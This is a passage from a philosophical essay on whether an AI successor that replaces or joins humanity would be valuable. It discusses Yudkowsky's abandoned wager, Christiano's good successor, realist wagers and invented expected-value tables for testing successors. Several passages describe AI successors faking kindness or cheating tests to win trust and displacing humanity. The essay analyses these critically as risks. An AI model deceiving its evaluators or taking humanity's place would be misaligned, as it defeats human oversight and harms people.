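That result is a good reason to reject similarity as a measure of consciousness and to doubt it as a measure of value. The commenter who discussed rats makes this objection by imagining a species that cannot feel pain as humans do. If its members valued only experiences like their own, they would see nothing wrong with torturing people. We would think they had missed something important, and we could make the same mistake about a successor. Similarity to humans is still useful evidence, because the human brain is the one thing we know can produce happiness. But a different kind of mind is not worthless just because we have less evidence about it.

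### Whether intelligence is evidence of value

Many people expect a much more intelligent being to be a better one. If they are right, we could learn something about a successor's value from its intelligence, which is much easier to measure. They might reason that great minds tend to agree about the truth. Mathematicians in different countries find the same prime numbers, so perhaps all sufficiently great minds would arrive at the same morality.

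The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. It holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. A chess program that gets stronger still plays only to win. Greater intelligence would help a machine whose only goal was making paperclips to make more of them, but would not by itself give it a reason to pursue a different goal.

Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still believe in moral truth. A con man may know that stealing a widow's savings is wrong and still use his understanding of her feelings to do it. For a successor's intelligence to make it good, the successor would have to be able to discover moral truths by reasoning, and discovering them would have to change what it did. Even if Kant was right that reason can move a rational being to act morally, people can be clever without being reasonable in this sense.

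Human history offers mixed evidence on whether intelligence leads to concern for others. Many people have come to care about foreigners, slaves and animals, often because somebody argued them into it. But those people were already capable of sympathy, and the arguments could appeal to it. Advanced education doesn't guarantee such concern either, since eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

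The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and today's AI systems learn a great deal from human writing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people dismiss AIs with their own purposes as worthless because they are picturing a machine that only makes paperclips. The evidence for this is weak and includes a Twitter poll, but the warning is reasonable. An estimate of a successor's value should therefore take into account how people are actually going to make it. Learning from human writing doesn't guarantee that a successor will share human values, however, since it could learn about those values without adopting them.

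Van Belle proposes several moral principles that highly sentient machines might follow, and says how confident he is in each. He has low confidence that beings become more moral as they become more conscious, because power corrupts and a machine might become powerful without becoming more conscious. He has high confidence that the morals of such beings would vary more than those of humans, so that the worst would be more malicious than we can imagine and the best far kinder. He stresses that he has no empirical evidence for any of this and that his confidence levels are subjective.

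If he is right about the variation, a successor's intelligence is evidence that its value will be far from zero, but not evidence of whether that value will be positive or negative.

The research organisation Forethought is more hopeful about convergence in its case for letting AIs make moral decisions. It notes that many philosophers think the objectively valuable things are whatever people would want after ideal reflection. An outcome that looks alien today might therefore be one that people would choose if they understood it better. Forethought adds that human values will probably change enormously over long periods anyway, so unfamiliar values are not a drawback specific to relying on AI.

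Strangeness alone is no sign of worthlessness. A medieval monk would have found a modern hospital very strange, and he might have come to admire it once he saw what it was for. But he would probably have found a modern bomb factory just as strange. To judge their worth, he would need somebody to explain both in terms of things he already cared about, such as healing the sick and not killing the innocent. People would need similar explanations from a successor, and some way to tell honest ones from clever excuses.

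Forethought also suggests a deal in which current human values would govern the nearby part of space while more distant parts were used to produce as much value as possible. Such a deal might protect people if the AIs were wrong about what was valuable. It would not make the distant parts valuable, and if the AIs had mistaken suffering for something good, those parts would contain a great deal of suffering.

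### Yudkowsky on fragile value

In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, hoped that a greater mind would discover what matters. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued instead that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the beings that shaped it inherited human values reliably and in detail.

He supports this by imagining minds that are perfect except that each lacks one human value. A mind that never got bored might find one ideal experience and repeat it forever. A second mind, which wanted the feelings that people want but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel as if it had made great discoveries and helped its friends without doing either. A third, which gave no value to conscious experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure whether this last mind is possible,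 because he finds consciousness confusing.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, because learning requires some exploration but only a limited amount. A woman who moves to a new town for a year would be sensible to try several restaurants in the first month, but by the eleventh she could keep going to the best one. Most people would still want a change, because humans enjoy novelty for its own sake. A mind without that taste could explore efficiently, find the best option, and then stick to it for billions of years.

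Yudkowsky thinks such a mind would have no reason to conclude that its goals were a mistake and change them, because it would judge them by the values it already had. By those values, repeating the best experience is the right thing to do. People who believe that reason alone can discover moral truths will disagree, but they have to explain what would start the mind looking for those truths.

Yudkowsky's example about boredom has a different weakness. A hedonist would say that if a mind repeats a perfect experience for ever and delights in it every time, its life contains an enormous amount of good. Moore would have objected that this life contains no love or knowledge. The example can show that such a future would be empty only if we already know which features of a life matter, which people don't know.

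He also accepts that a future could lose some human values without becoming worthless. A successor might have no sense of humour, for example, and still have friendships and curiosity. He claims only that there are several values whose loss would ruin everything, and he doesn't say how many. His examples therefore don't show how much of human morality a successor would have to inherit for its future to be worth having.

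His reply to people who accuse him of narrow-mindedness is more convincing. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like humans, whose pleasures he couldn't imagine and whose lives he could never follow. He thinks the future will look like this if things go right, but that it won't happen by accident. People who imagine a galaxy of strange and wonderful beings are drawing on human values such as curiosity, freedom and delight, even if they don't notice it, and a machine built to make paperclips would not aim for such a galaxy.

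Not knowing a successor's value is no reason to expect that value to be great. Almost every page of random letters is gibberish, though one might be a beautiful poem in a language that no human speaks. Being unable to read a page is not evidence that it contains a poem, but we would have better reason to hope if we knew that a poet had written it. In the same way, people need to know something about how a successor came to have its goals before they can expect those goals to be good.

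### Christiano's simulated civilisations

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what to do if people could not make AI reliably pursue human wishes. He asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4, describes his distinction between an AI that can suffer and an AI whose preferences are good. Compassionate people may confuse the two. It would be wrong to torture a cruel emperor, because he can feel pain, but his capacity for pain is no reason to help him conquer the world.

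Christiano thinks people who would be happy with whatever their AI descendants did are usually comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing something like profit. That might be morally valuable, but it isn't obvious why it would be.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a bet with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction has a value of 0 and the future with an obedient AI has a value of 100, the bet is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. A good successor must therefore be worth more than 90, so being better than extinction is not enough.

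To show that good successors are possible, Christiano describes a plan that he admits is insane and hopelessly impractical. People would simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produced an intelligent civilisation, repeating this as often as necessary. When a civilisation was slightly less advanced than ours, the people running the simulation would show it the real world and give it control. Its members would run on computers, so they could think much faster than biological humans and would survive most ecological disasters.

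Some evolved civilisations would be cruel, so Christiano adds a test. People would let the simulated civilisation take over only if they found that it would itself give control to another decent civilisation rather than run a serious risk of extinction. If decent civilisations everywhere followed this rule, they would in effect swap homes, while cruel ones would be left to face their own risk of extinction. He thinks people might even have a selfish reason to follow the rule, because they can't be sure that they aren't in such a simulation themselves, being tested for kindness by somebody who may let them out.

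An advantage of this plan is that nobody has to inspect an alien mind and work out what its experiences are worth. If the simulated beings came about in much the same way as humans did, whatever makes human life valuable is probably present in theirs too, including features that people don't know are important. But the plan doesn't support helping a successor because its value is unknown, since Christiano makes his successor a good bet by making it as much like humanity as he can.

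Even so, he may not have made it enough like humanity. If integrated information theory is correct, a simulated civilisation could write songs, hold elections and pass every test of kindness while none of its citizens felt anything. If the theory is wrong and they did have feelings, people would have subjected them to all the disease, hunger and violence that evolution involves. The commentary on Christiano's plan raises this worry about suffering, and also points out that a civilisation might pretend to be kind. It would have good reason to pretend if it suspected it was being tested.

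Christiano treats a probably good successor as a fallback. If people can build an AI that does what they want, he thinks they should choose that instead, because it would leave them time to think before doing anything irreversible. He guessed that such successors might recover 25 per cent of the value lost to an unaligned AI, but added that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90.

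### What Alexander would want in a successor

Alexander approaches the problem by asking what he would miss. In *Should The Future Be Human?* he tells two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy while most humans stay behind or peacefully die out. Their art means no more to us than James Joyce's *Ulysses* would to a caveman, but it is still art, and they still squabble about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and he lists the traits that would make it acceptable:

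- Consciousness. Its permanent disappearance from the universe might be a total loss.
- Individuality. He would prefer many distinct beings to a single hive mind.
- Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.
- A refusal to take humanity's place by force.

Some of these traits are more likely than others to appear without deliberate effort. Even a machine built only to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it would have no such reason to compose music. Alexander suspects that human music is mostly a side effect of how the brain works, and that people make much of their art to impress each other. Designers who cared only about efficiency might therefore produce a successor that was brilliant at engineering but made no music. He doubts that merging with machines would preserve these traits either. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess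 champion, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone, but now the humans add nothing.

The list is more useful than Faggella's signs of greatness, since a machine could do extraordinary things with matter and have none of these traits. It also shows how much a judgment of a successor's value depends on which features matter. Alexander doesn't explain why a happy hive mind would be worth less than a happy crowd. He might say that friendship, argument and love need more than one person, but a hive mind might have goods that a crowd could never have. A successor could lack most of what he asks for and still be very valuable. Since he doesn't list happiness, it could also have art and philosophy but live in misery.

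To illustrate his last condition, he imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than humans, but he thinks even Larry Page would want to fight them. If they plan to kill everyone, he says, they are not as superior as they think. That may be true, but even if they were superior, they would not be entitled to take the Earth's resources, and humans would still have the right to fight back.

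A peaceful record from before the successor had much power would also be weak evidence. A machine that depended on humans for its electricity might be polite to them whatever it wanted. Alexander accepts that the successors he would trust will not appear by default. He thinks making them would take the same work as being able to trust them with decisions about humanity's future. If so, people who want a valuable successor need to learn a lot more about minds before they try to build one.

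### Roden and Hoel

Roden and Hoel both think people cannot judge posthuman lives today. Roden concludes that this gives people a reason to bring posthumans about, while Hoel concludes that humanity should stay human.

Roden defines a posthuman by its independence from the network of people, languages, cities and machines that humans live in. Every part of this network depends on the rest. A phone can't build or charge itself, and a person without language or tools can't do much either. Something that came out of the network through technical change, and could then survive and reproduce outside it, would be posthuman. Many different technologies might have this result, so the definition doesn't specify what posthumans would think or feel. Roden argues that nobody could find this out without letting the process happen and seeing what came of it.

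He also thinks people have a duty to evaluate what their technology may lead to, because posthumans could be transcendently good or could destroy humanity. He argues that if people can evaluate posthumans only once some exist, they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. He allows that people might be able to understand posthumans, since the change might be gradual and some beings might think in both the old and new ways and act as interpreters.

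A problem with his argument is that making a posthuman would reveal its value too late. People have a duty to evaluate posthumans mainly because they must decide whether to make them, and by then they would have decided. Similarly, a woman who finds a strange mushroom could learn whether it was poisonous by eating it, but too late to help her decide whether to eat it.

Roden's best defence is that the change could come in stages. The woman could touch the mushroom to her lip first, and people could begin with a small alteration to a volunteer who could report what it was like. That would be a good way to learn about augmented humans, but it would tell people much less about a machine that had never been human. Such a machine would still be hard to evaluate once it existed, because the people with the telescope could watch it move every moon and not know whether it was happy.

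Roden also considers the objection that people should avoid steps that might end terribly. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving a technology up. This is a fair point against such a strict rule. A more moderate rule would require some evidence of danger first, and he thinks that evidence will not appear until the technology is nearly ready to produce posthumans. He notes that nobody who read Boole and Frege on logic in the nineteenth century could have predicted how computers would change the world. But this reply supports developing the technology only until warning signs appear.

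Hoel thinks human morality no longer applies when beings become too different from humans. Murder is terrible for a person, but he asks what it would mean to a planet-sized mind that lost one of its members, or to a digital mind with endless copies of itself. He concludes that nothing interesting can be said about the ethics of such societies and that people should keep the future human. His test of a human future is whether its civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare and parts of its life would resemble what Shakespeare wrote about. He admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective".

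If people cannot judge inhuman futures, however, they cannot judge them to be bad. Yet Hoel calls several of them horrors. He fears that genetically designed people would despise everyone else, that unconscious machines would end consciousness, and that linking brains together might merge billions of people into one mind and leave nobody else. These objections are intelligible, and they are judgments about inhuman futures, so Hoel knows more about such futures than his argument allows.

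He is more convincing about what humans already have. He knows that human life contains love, jokes and music, but he doesn't know whether a successor's life would. He admits that a human future may include religious wars and another holocaust, so choosing the familiar doesn't guarantee a good result. One of his readers argues that human nature is the danger, since people care far more about a small inconvenience today than a disaster tomorrow, and are wiping out other species as a result. If changing that part of human nature would prevent great harm, a civilisation could change it and still enjoy *Hamlet*.

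We can't choose between Roden and Hoel on the basis of ignorance alone, because Roden's argument also relies on a duty to find out, and Hoel's on a belief that human life is precious. Even people who don't share Hoel's love of humanity have a reason to stay human for now, since they can still change their minds when they know more, and creating an independent successor may be irreversible. But this is a reason to wait, and Hoel wants "humans forever". If scientists learned how to tell whether another kind of mind was happy, and people worked out what else mattered in its life, his claim that nobody could judge such a mind would no longer be a reason to refuse.

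## The wager that a greater mind will discover what matters

One argument for creating a successor is that it could find out what has value, which humans have failed to do. Because this is its task, the successor need not be happy or even conscious, and nobody has to judge what it would be worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this argument in the late 1990s and later gave it up.

### Yudkowsky's argument

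Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, told his readers that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". By the meaning of life he meant something practical: which choice is the intelligent one, or why anybody should get up in the morning. His reasoning, which he also argued out on a mailing list, went like this:

1. Either something has objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, or nothing does.
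2. If nothing does, no choice is better or worse than any other.
3. If something does, humans don't know what it is, and a much more intelligent mind is the best means of finding out.
4. Such a mind would do whatever it found to be right.
5. So people should create one.

| | Nothing has value | Something has objective value |
|---|---|---|
| Create a greater mind | No choice is better or worse | The mind finds out what matters and pursues it |
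| Don't create one | No choice is better or worse | People go on guessing |

Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. In this table, creating the mind dominates. Let *p* be the probability that something has objective value, and *a* the advantage of creating the mind if it does. The expected advantage of creating it is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is above zero even if *p* is one in a million. Yudkowsky (1999) put this more formally in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a message to Nick Bostrom. He wrote that the possibility that all goals have zero value "cancels out", so a reasoner can act as if something has value without assuming that it does.

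Yudkowsky called his general outlook Externalism and gave it three rules in *Re: Subjective Morality* (1999). The rules are that right and wrong are facts like the mass of a particle, that nobody knows what they are, and that they are probably as strange as quantum physics, since human instincts have no influence on them. He said that if he knew the objective morality, he wouldn't be building superintelligences to tell him. In a passage that Fabulich (1998) quotes, he compared moral questions to a flat, featureless space in which humans have no perceptions and no way to test the value of any choice.

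Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member of the list, asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the value the machine discovered would be positive. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that there was no way of knowing whether life was good or bad, but that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out and act on the answer. By this standard, the wager would succeed even if the machine concluded that life was bad and ended it.

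The argument therefore values the successor only for what it might discover, as one values a telescope, so an unfeeling machine would do as well as a blissful one. It gives no reason to think that the successor's existence would be good in itself.

### Value for one agent and not another

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out a case that the table leaves out, in which something has value for one agent and none for another. Fabulich was replying to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document in which Yudkowsky used the same reasoning. Fabulich argued that if "some goals have value" refers to objective value, then it and "all goals have zero value" are not the only possibilities.

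His example was an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may give this result a positive value while he gives it a negative one. If all value is value for someone, neither of them is making a mistake, and Fabulich would be right to oppose building the AI. Here is the table with his case added, as it looks to a person deciding whether to build:

| | Nothing has value | Something has objective value | Things have value only for particular agents |
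|---|---|---|---|
| Create a greater mind | No choice is better or worse | The mind finds out what matters and pursues it | The mind pursues what has value for it, perhaps at the person's expense |
| Don't create one | No choice is better or worse | People go on guessing | The person keeps what has value for her |

Creating the mind no longer dominates, because in the last column it may do worse than not creating it. It won't do worse for everyone. Someone who cares about the flourishing of strange new beings might be delighted by what the machine did, and so might anyone whose goals it happened to share. But the spare-parts case is enough to break the wager, because Fabulich needs only one case in which creating the mind is a mistake.

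If *q* is the probability that value exists only for particular agents, and *b* is what the person would lose in that case, the expected advantage of creating the mind is *p* × *a* − *q* × *b*. The probabilities no longer drop out, so to tell whether this is positive, she has to estimate how likely each kind of value is and how much is at stake. The wager was so attractive because it did not require those estimates.

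Yudkowsky replied the same day that his scheme did not assume that value was the same for everyone. It assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This may work as a defence of the machine's design, since a machine can look for whatever is correct by its own standards. But if the best option is best only for the AI, a person who would end up as spare parts has no reason to build it.

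He had a better reply, which was to deny that subjective value counts. In January, Yudkowsky had written that "subjective" means "evolution is pulling my strings". He wanted a chain of reasons that started from a blank slate, without assuming, for example, that happiness is good. But that standard would also rule out people's taste for consistency and their trust in their own reasoning, because evolution gave them those too. Earlier the same day, Yudkowsky had conceded that nobody could prove that reason is valid, and said that he used logic because he had no alternative. Someone who cares about her children could say the same about caring, so he needs to explain why he may start from unproven logic but she may not start from love.

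### Kahane and Parfit

Philosophers have since proposed similar wagers against nihilism, the view that nothing matters. These wagers descend from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the best bet, because a believer gains everything if God exists and loses little if he doesn't. The standard objection to Pascal's argument is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing in the wrong god.

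Guy Kahane's 2017 version of the wager is about what to believe. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether people believe this. If some things do matter, people who wrongly believed in nihilism would stop caring about them, and that would be a great loss. So it is better to believe that something matters. O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, explains that this works only if people's ordinary values are roughly right. Another critic, Peterson, points out that if those values are badly wrong, believing that things matter could lead people to act worse than if they believed in nothing, as a sincere inquisitor might. Kahane replies that people's values are somewhat more likely than not to be roughly right, but O'Neill doubts that Kahane is entitled to assume even that.

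This objection is harder for Yudkowsky to answer than for Kahane, because Yudkowsky's second rule is that nobody has any idea what matters. If so, it might be objectively wrong to create a mind that never asked to exist, or to use up the stars it would run on. He could reply that the machine would discover the mistake and stop, but by then it would already exist and might have used up some of the stars. If he instead called these possibilities far-fetched, he would be relying on the human moral judgment he had dismissed. And if that judgment is reliable, the wager becomes a reason to protect what people already value, including from greater minds.

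O'Neill also discusses an objection from a critic named Jeffrey, who argues that if nothing matters, outcomes have no value at all, not even zero, so nobody can weigh them against outcomes that do have value. O'Neill agrees that expected values make no sense in that case, but thinks dominance still does, because an option can't be worse than another if neither has any value. This would answer the objection for Yudkowsky's first table but not for the second, where no option dominates and a defender has to weigh the cases against one another.

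Derek Parfit's wager avoids Kahane's assumption about people's values. It concerns irreducibly normative truths, which are truths about what people ought to do or believe that can't be restated as facts about psychology or the rest of nature. If there are such truths, Parfit thought, one of them is that people ought to believe in them. If there are none, there is nothing that people ought or ought not to believe, so it can't be true that they ought not to believe in such truths. Beardsley (2022), in *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?*, defends this reasoning and argues that it is stronger than Kahane's, partly because people who deny that anything has value independently of anyone's attitudes often still care about justice and suffering. O'Neill thinks Parfit's wager also faces a version of the other-gods problem.

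Even if Parfit's wager succeeds, it supports only believing that there is something people ought to do, and a person can believe that without doing anything. Yudkowsky's wager is an argument for building something that may take over the world, where a mistake would do much more harm than a false belief.

O'Neill proposes her own wager for sceptics who have no opinion about whether there are reasons to do anything or what those reasons might be. She argues that reflecting on their situation would motivate them to try to act on any reasons there are, even if they never came to believe that any exist. This is close to acting as if something matters. But a sceptic who wants to act on unknown reasons will first want to learn what they are. Building a superintelligence is only one way to learn this, and it would be hard to undo.

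### Carlsmith's buttons

Joe Carlsmith argues against the assumption that people can ignore the case in which objective value doesn't exist. Non-naturalist realism is the view that some facts about what matters don't depend on minds and aren't facts about the natural world. Some philosophers think this view is probably false but act as if it were true, because they think nothing, or almost nothing, would matter otherwise. Carlsmith calls this "the realist's wager".

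He imagines Martha, an angel who knows the truth about value and offers people bets on it. In one, she will pay you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. If you give realism a 1 per cent chance of being true and think there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing matters, then by the wager's reasoning you should accept. The burnings would happen only if nothing matters, so they count for nothing in the calculation, and the 1 per cent chance of $100 makes the bet worth a dollar.

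Few people are that sure nothing would matter in a purely natural world, so Carlsmith offers a second bet with less extreme odds. In it, you give 10 per cent to realism, 1 per cent to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89 per cent to nihilism. Martha has a red button that saves one life if realism is true and a blue button that saves ten lives if realism is false.

| | Realism (10%) | Things matter in a natural world (1%) | Nihilism (89%) | Expected lives saved, leaving out nihilism |
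|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | 1 life | None | None | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Blue button | None | 10 lives | 10 lives | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |

Under the wager, the two buttons are equally good, even though the blue one has a 90 per cent chance of saving ten people and the red one has a 10 per cent chance of saving one. If the blue button saved nine people instead of ten, you would have to press the red one. Some people think that things would matter ten times as much if realism were true, and they would have to press red unless blue saved at least a hundred. Carlsmith would press blue even if it gave only a 50 per cent chance of saving one life when realism was false.

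He explains well what goes wrong. If nihilism is true, there are no facts about what people should care about, so there is no fact that they should be indifferent. A nihilist may still hate the thought of children burning, and her theory gives her no reason to stop. A defender of the wager can answer that her hatred has no justification if nihilism is true. That is right, but indifference has no justification either, so she might as well go by what she cares about.

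This is a problem for the first column of Yudkowsky's table, which even Fabulich had not challenged. By the wager's logic, if nothing has value, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. Yudkowsky accepted this at the time, so he could ignore the danger in every case except the one where he expected the machine to do right. But a parent who thought nothing objectively mattered would still not want the machine to kill her children.

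Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how people should treat disagreement among experts. He cites a survey in which 56.4 per cent of philosophers favoured moral realism and 27.7 per cent rejected it. He agrees that people who doubt realism should take it seriously because so many able people accept it, but says they should then also take its opponents seriously. Most of those opponents think things matter to people even if there is no moral truth. The wager requires the stakes to be zero if there is no moral truth, and they are not zero if the opponents' view has even a modest chance of being right.

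### Finding what matters and acting on it

Even if something does have objective value, the wager still depends on the greater mind both finding it and acting on it.

Yudkowsky's account of why humans have failed to discover what matters makes it harder to believe that a greater mind would succeed. If people lack any perception of value, more intelligence may not give them one, just as getting better at chess doesn't give a sense of smell to a woman born without it. Perhaps a mind could discover value by pure reasoning, as mathematicians discover theorems, but humans can reason too and should be able to make a start.

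On the mailing list, Bostrom (1998) called the argument interesting but unsound, because he rejected the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Yudkowsky replied that he should have distinguished absolute knowledge from probabilistic knowledge, and that rational debate was impossible with people who were absolutely convinced. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens his case for haste. If people have some evidence about what is right, they can add to it without a successor. If they have none, they can't tell a machine that has found the answer from one that is talking nonsense.

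The builders would face the same difficulty when they wrote the program. A program that searches for prime numbers contains a test for being prime, and one that searches for objective value would need a test for that. Yudkowsky suggested defining objective morality as the set of choices that a superintelligence makes. This guarantees that the search succeeds, but only by counting whatever the machine does as the answer. He hoped that all superintelligences would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with, or would at least rule out some choices as wrong. In the same message, though, he acknowledged that they might be sensitive to their starting conditions, in which case two machines might agree only because they had similar makers.

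A machine that found the answer might still not act on it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that a machine that began with no goals would avoid this problem, since any machine able to reason about goals in general would produce some of its own. For instance, it would work out that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, and so would start thinking about the unknown goal that has value. But a machine with no goals has no reason to carry out this reasoning or to act on the result. It would need to begin with the goal of doing what is correct. It would then no longer be a machine without goals, and its good behaviour would depend on whether its builders gave it the right one.

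People also might not want the greater mind to act on what it discovers. Tomasik asks what they would do if objective morality turned out to command them to eat live babies. He thinks most would regard such a morality as an evil to get rid of. A realist can object that no true morality would command this, but that objection is harder for Yudkowsky to make because he had insisted that objective morality is probably as unintuitive as quantum physics.

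Much of this danger comes from asking one machine both to discover what matters and to act on it. A mind that discovered what matters could explain its findings and leave people to decide what to do. The best reasons for letting the machine act by itself are that people might not understand the explanation, or might understand it and be too selfish to act. But people can't know that either will happen until they hear the explanation, so the wager gives them more reason to want an adviser than a successor.

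Bostrom suggested a different safeguard in 1999. If a superintelligence will discover objective morality and correct its own values, he argued, people lose nothing by giving it respect for human rights to start with. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this, but would rather explain a goal's benefits to the machine than impose the goal, because he feared that a conflict between imposed and discovered goals might drive the machine insane. The proposal is a large improvement on the wager because it gives people some protection if there is no objective morality to discover.

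### Why Yudkowsky gave it up

By September 2000, Yudkowsky had moved towards Bostrom's proposal. In *Re: Goals*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he now believed, as he had not two years earlier, that designers could give an AI default goals to use if there turned out to be no "meaning of life". He had divided his own goals in the same way, with one set in case morality was objective and another in case it was subjective. The second set fills the gap that Fabulich had pointed out.

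In a message archived under January 2002, Yudkowsky called the FAQ "a bit obsolete" and referred readers to his newer work on friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a different goal for a friendly superintelligence, called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would act on that. The AI would still have something to discover, but the answer would depend on human minds instead of existing independently of them for any sufficiently intelligent being to find.

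He later attributed his old view to the "mind projection fallacy", in which people mistake a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world. Right actions had seemed to him to have an inherent, indescribable rightness, and he had taken this for a fact like any other. Because he had believed that no human could explain this rightness, he hadn't tried to, and had left the problem to the machine. People who still believe in objective value won't accept this diagnosis, but they can accept the practical lesson that calling a question too hard for humans doesn't make it safe to hand over.

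One of his readers objected that the new plan discards the possibility that morality is objective. If humanity's deepest values contain a mistake, the reader argued, an AI that extrapolates from them will preserve it forever. Another reader answered that if people, on reflection, wanted to follow an objective morality, an AI acting on their considered wishes would look for one. This reply is fair if people would want that. If they wouldn't, the critic still has a complaint, but most people would reject it even after careful thought.

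The original wager still has a few admirers. *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?* takes the FAQ to conclude that the meaning of life is the singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. It calls this very logical, but notes that Yudkowsky is now terrified of the singularity. Another reader searched online for people who still believed the argument, and thought Yudkowsky had abandoned it for irrational reasons. The realist's wager, which makes the same argument without the machine, has had more support. Tomasik reports that some effective altruists in Oxford have defended it.

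## The expected value of helping a successor that may be good, empty or bad

Yudkowsky wanted a wager that would work whatever the probabilities were, and Fabulich showed that it failed by describing one case in which people could lose. The third premise of the argument from unknown value, that helping a successor grow is the best way to secure its value, faces a similar difficulty because a successor might turn out wonderful, empty or dreadful. Whether helping is best depends on how likely each result is, how much it would matter, and what people would give up to help.

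### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory could help a successor grow. The successor has a 30 per cent chance of being good, with an absolute value of +100. It has a 50 per cent chance of being empty, with no experiences and a value of 0, and a 20 per cent chance of being bad, with a value of −100. A future in which humans carry on without it is worth 20.

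If the successor displaces humanity, people who help it lose humanity's value of 20 and get whatever the successor is worth. The expected value of helping is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 10. Never helping is worth 20, so people should not help, even though a good successor would be worth five times as much as humanity and the successor is more likely to be good than bad. The most likely result of helping, with a probability of 0.5, is that people give up their own future for a successor worth nothing.

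If humans and the successor can both flourish, people keep their 20 and the expected value of helping rises to 30. They should now help the successor, even though they know no more about it than before. This assumes that even a bad successor would leave humans alone. If a bad one would also ruin the human future, helping would be worth 26, which is still better than never helping. So the decision depends heavily on whether the successor has to replace humanity or only needs some of the energy and materials that humans aren't using.

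Suppose again that the successor would displace humanity, but people can test it before deciding whether to help. With a perfect test, they would help a good successor and otherwise keep the human future, for an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. If they decide today, the best they can get is 20. The difference of 24 is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until they know more. The test is worth running as long as the money and delay it requires reduce the expected value by no more than 24.

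A real test would make mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever kind of successor it is used on:

- A good successor passes with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which contributes 24.
- An empty one passes with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which contributes nothing.
- A bad one passes with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which takes away 4.
- The remaining 0.62 is the chance that the successor fails and humans carry on, which contributes 12.4.

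The total is 32.4. This mediocre test is still much better than helping at once or never helping.

The test is less useful if bad successors are good at cheating. A cruel and clever successor might have a reason to look good, while an empty one has no particular reason to. If every bad successor passed, and the test stayed 80 per cent reliable for the other two kinds, testing would be worth only 13.2 and people would do better never to help. A test's average accuracy therefore matters less than how often it catches the successors that would do the most harm.

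### Raising the stakes

Someone who believes in a magnificent successor will think +100 is far too low. The table shows the expected value if a good successor is worth 1,000, and then if, in addition, a bad one is worth −1,000. The successor displaces humanity in every case, and the probabilities stay the same.

| | Good 100, bad −100 | Good 1,000, bad −100 | Good 1,000, bad −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
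| Never help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Help now | 10 | 280 | 100 |
| Help if it passes a perfect test | 44 | 314 | 314 |
| Help if it passes an 80% test | 32.4 | 248.4 | 212.4 |

In the middle column, helping immediately is better than using the 80 per cent test. The test wrongly rejects one good successor in five, and each of those mistakes now loses 980, while helping a bad successor by mistake loses only 120. This column favours the argument from unknown value most, because people who insisted on a fairly reliable test would do worse than people who helped without one.

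That result depends on three assumptions. The first is that good successors are much better than bad ones are bad. If a bad successor is worth −1,000, as in the last column, helping now is worth 100 and using the 80 per cent test is worth 212.4, so the cautious option is much better. A successor's unknown evils could be as great as its unknown goods.

The result also depends on how reliable the test is. With the middle column's values, using a test that was right 90 per cent of the time would be slightly better than helping now.

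The other assumption is that people must obey the test and that its rejections are final. In the middle column, a successor that has failed still has about a 10 per cent chance of being good, and helping it has an expected value of about 71. Someone who cared only about expected value and was free to ignore the test would therefore help whatever the result, so the test would make no difference to her. If a bad successor is worth −1,000, however, helping a successor that has failed has an expected value of about −161, and she should follow the test.

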